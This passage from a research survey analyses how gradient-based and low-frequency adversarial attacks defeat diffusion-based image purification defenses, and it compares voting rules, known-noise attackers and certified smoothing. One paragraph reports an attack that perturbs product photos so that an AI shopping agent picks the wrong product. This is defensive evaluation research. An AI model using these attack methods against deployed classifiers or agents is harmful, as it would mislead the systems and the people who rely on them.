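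Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation in *DiffBreak*. Their theorem states that an attack with accurate gradients optimizes the whole denoising process, and so steers the diffusion model towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This challenges the designers' argument that a purifier is safe because it only produces natural-looking pictures. The notation treats the model's weights as if they depended on the input, although they stay fixed throughout. With fixed weights, the result follows from the chain rule. It explains why the purifier offers no separate barrier to a gradient attack, but only experiments can show how far an attacker can steer the model within a given budget.

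### One purification, ten purifications or a vote

DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the same attacked image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Athalye and colleagues had sometimes required an image to be misclassified in ten runs out of ten, but *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) counts an image as broken if any of *N* purifications fails. Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that an attacker can submit an image repeatedly, and that testing a single purification overlooks this risk. They usually set *N* to 10, reasoning that a login system, for example, would block the attacker after that many attempts.

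Kassis and colleagues point out that many services, such as spam filters, don't keep count. They propose that the defender should purify the input several times and use the majority label. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of attack. Suppose an attacked image fails on 30% of draws:

| Rule | Chance that the defense survives |
| --- | --- |
| One purification | 70% |
| Worst of ten | 3% |
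| Majority of ten | 95% |

The table below gives their results on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The middle row comes from the *DiffHammer* code, in which Kassis and colleagues found errors, and the last row uses their corrected gradients.

| Gradient | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
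| Full gradient, earlier code | 36.91 | not reported | 31.05 | not reported |
| Full gradient, corrected | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |

In this comparison, BPDA was more effective than an incorrectly computed full gradient. Some of the difference between the last two rows may come from the switch from PGD in the earlier code to AutoAttack in the corrected version. But the corrected code also made two other attacks much stronger. For example, it lowered DiffPure's robustness to the attack from *DiffHammer* from 22.66% to 10.16%.

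Under the majority rule, replacing BPDA with accurate gradients lowers DiffPure's robust accuracy by 33 points, about twice the drop under the worst-of-ten rule. A single failure is enough under the worst-of-ten rule, so some of a weak attack's successes come from chance. The attack also checks ten purifications at each of its 100 steps and stops at the first failure, so an image can get far more than ten chances to fail. A failure on the attacker's copy may not recur on the real system, because the real system draws new noise.

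Which robustness figure applies to DiffPure depends on the threat model. If the attacker can resubmit an image and needs only one success, the worst-of-ten figure of 17.19% is reasonable and may even overstate the defense's robustness. If the defender uses majority voting, the relevant figure is 39.45%, but each classification then requires ten purifications. For the original DiffPure against an attacker who gets one attempt, about 46% remains the best estimate. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the treatment of randomness in these tests as still under debate.

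The majority results also allow a comparison between the special attacks and the plain one. With corrected gradients, adding the extra loss from *DiffAttack* gave no improvement on DiffPure, where accuracy was 39.45% under both attacks. On ImageNet, with a transformer as the classifier, the extra loss made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy at 42.21% compared with 32.81% under the plain attack. If vanishing gradients had been a serious obstacle, the extra loss should have helped. The attack from *DiffHammer* beat the plain attack by three images on DiffPure but was clearly worse on GDMP.

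### Attackers who know the noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested an attacker that is stronger than the usual white-box attacker because it also knows the exact noise the defense will draw. They gave the attacker the noise from the first phase, the denoising phase, or both.

A DDPM purifier lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew all of the noise. A DDIM purifier adds no noise while denoising, so knowing the initial noise was enough. *PurSAMERE* reprints the CIFAR-10 accuracies, 16.8% for DDPM and 4.98% for DDIM. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defense's robustness comes mainly from randomness, and much less from pushing images back towards natural ones.

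Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, had concluded the opposite. They fixed DiffPure's initial noise and found that it kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random version. Alternating between just three fixed noise patterns restored accuracy to 88%. They inferred that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising. But later attacks brought the random version down to 46%, so their attack was much weaker. The 67% may also reflect a weak attack, which makes the later result more convincing.

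Using the known-noise figures as DiffPure's robust accuracy would be unfair, since a real system can draw noise that nobody could predict. The figures do show that, for any particular draw, an adversarial example nearly always exists within the perturbation budget, so the attacker's problem is to find one that works for most draws.

*PurSAMERE* purifies an input by searching near it for an image that a score model, a close relative of a diffusion model, can reconstruct well from noisy copies. It kept 69.08% accuracy when an attacker who knew its seed ran a 20-step attack. The paper compares this with 39.16% for the best earlier purifier under known noise. However, the attack was straight-through, and the same kind of test had made DiffPure look 35 points more robust than the surrogate process did. The search consists largely of differentiable operations, so an attacker could backpropagate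 through much of it. Until somebody does, the 69% is a weak upper bound on the purifier's accuracy under attack.

### A limit on appearance instead of pixels

The lowest figures in *DiffBreak* come from an attack with a different budget. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, and the purifier's noise drowns out much of that fine pattern. Kassis and colleagues therefore made smooth changes that extend over many pixels. Their attack passes the image through a chain of filters, with a separate set of weights at every pixel, and optimizes these weights along with a direct change δ to the image:

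$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \ell(F_\theta(x+\delta), y) + c\cdot\max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, F_\theta(x+\delta)) - 0.05,\; 0\right)$$

*F* is the chain of filters with weights θ, and ℓ is small when the defended classifier is wrong. LPIPS compares two pictures by their activations inside a neural network, and it matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do. The second term is zero when the picture is within an LPIPS distance of 0.05 of the original.

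The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even under majority voting. GDMP's accuracy fell below 0.5% in every case.

The attack doesn't limit how much a single pixel may change, so these results don't refute a claim about changes of at most 8/255. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, leaving 0.78%, which suggests that the new budget is hard for any kind of defense. Kassis and colleagues reply that earlier work had already tested DiffPure against an attack that bends the image instead of limiting pixel changes. The result is therefore relevant to the broader claim that purification handles unfamiliar attacks, one of its main attractions over adversarial training.

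### What the defenders can still claim

DiffPure keeps about 46% accuracy under the best attacks that follow its original rules. The classifier it protects was not adversarially trained and falls to 0% without DiffPure. The 46% is similar to the accuracy of the first adversarially trained networks but well below the current best.

Papers on newer purifiers report much higher accuracy. The defense in *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the input towards what a diffusion model predicts at several noise levels, instead of adding noise and removing it once. One version, TARO-2-AA, also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations. AAOpt and Score-Opt-O are earlier defenses of the same general type. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks have a budget of 8/255, and the third is the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*.

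| Defense | PGD with an approximated gradient | AutoAttack with the full gradient | Low-frequency attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 51.25 | not reported | 0.0 |
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96 | 74.22 | not reported |
| AAOpt | 85.12 | 85.54 | 85.41 |
| TARO-2 | 88.27 | 71.09 | not reported |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91 | 87.50 | 90.10 |

Wesego and Rooshenas warn that omitting higher-order derivatives can severely inflate the scores of such defenses. They also checked whether a deliberate gradient stop inside their method was responsible for its results, and found that removing it lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

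The table still gives reasons for caution. TARO-2, the plain version, lost 17 points when the attack used the full gradient, so the approximation in the first column can be poor. AutoAttack isn't reliably a stronger test than PGD. It left Score-Opt-O more accurate than PGD did, and Lee and Kim had also found it weak against purifiers. A long PGD attack with the full gradient would be more informative. The samples were also small, with 128 images for AutoAttack and 64 for the low-frequency attack. TARO-2-AA may be much more robust than DiffPure, but these results come from its own designers, as DiffPure's first published figures did.

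### Evaluations in 2026

Researchers now generally accept that purifiers should be tested with full gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses checkpointing and notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but still reports AutoAttack results for comparison with adversarial training. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a method for computing exact gradients through several kinds of random purifiers, including diffusion-based ones.

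Some evaluators still fall back on BPDA to save compute. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) purifies sound recordings before checking whether they are fake. It uses BPDA with averaging because backpropagating through the denoising is too computationally demanding, and it leaves one competing purifier out of the adaptive test because that purifier needs three diffusion passes per evaluation. Given what BPDA missed on images, such results are weak evidence of how these defenses would fare against an attacker with more compute.

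Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers for an AI agent that picks products from a web-shop page. The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64/255, a visible amount. Against an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the purifier, accuracy was 87.5% with their main diffusion purifier and 40.0% with JPEG compression. Against one who attacked through the purifier, accuracy fell to 57.5% and 8.3%. A version of the diffusion purifier that added more noise to most of the page kept 80.8%, but its accuracy on untouched pages was slightly lower.

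Lin and colleagues treated the way the agent combines several purifications into one decision as part of the defense, and fixed it in advance. They extended the attack from 60 to 180 steps to test whether it had converged, and checked that accuracy didn't rise with the budget. They call the adaptive figures upper bounds. That description is accurate, given only 60 pages, two noise draws per step and a 95% interval from 45% to 70% around the 57.5% figure.

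### Private purifiers

Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could use private random dynamics, so that the process an attacker optimizes against differs from the one the defender runs. Diffusion purification would then depend on a secret, much as the keyed defenses do. They add that designers would have to avoid just masking the gradient again.

Keeping only the purifier private seems to gain the defender little, because different purifiers tend to let the same changes through. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on a diffusion purifier with just three denoising steps, then tested them on other purifiers that the attacker had no access to. With a budget of 4/255, the images fooled the defended classifier 80.4% of the time on average, across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion.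 The attacker did know the classifier, so hiding that as well would make the attack harder.

### Guarantees without a gradient

Certified smoothing avoids the argument about gradients altogether. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, denoises and classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the correct label wins with probability at least *p* over the noise, where *p* is above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

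$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32.

The defender can only estimate *p* by sampling, which is why the method takes a lot of computation. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If ten copies all agree, the same calculation gives *p* ≥ 0.501 and a radius below 0.001. A majority vote over ten purifications therefore provides practically no guarantee, even when it is unanimous.

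The certified radii are also small compared with the budgets in this section. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74. Kassis and colleagues leave certified defenses out of their attacks because they consider the sampling too computationally demanding to be practical and because an imperceptible change can exceed the certified radius. Within that radius, however, the guarantee covers every possible attack. It would hold even if the denoiser were non-differentiable, because the proof uses only the added noise and how often the classifier predicts each label.
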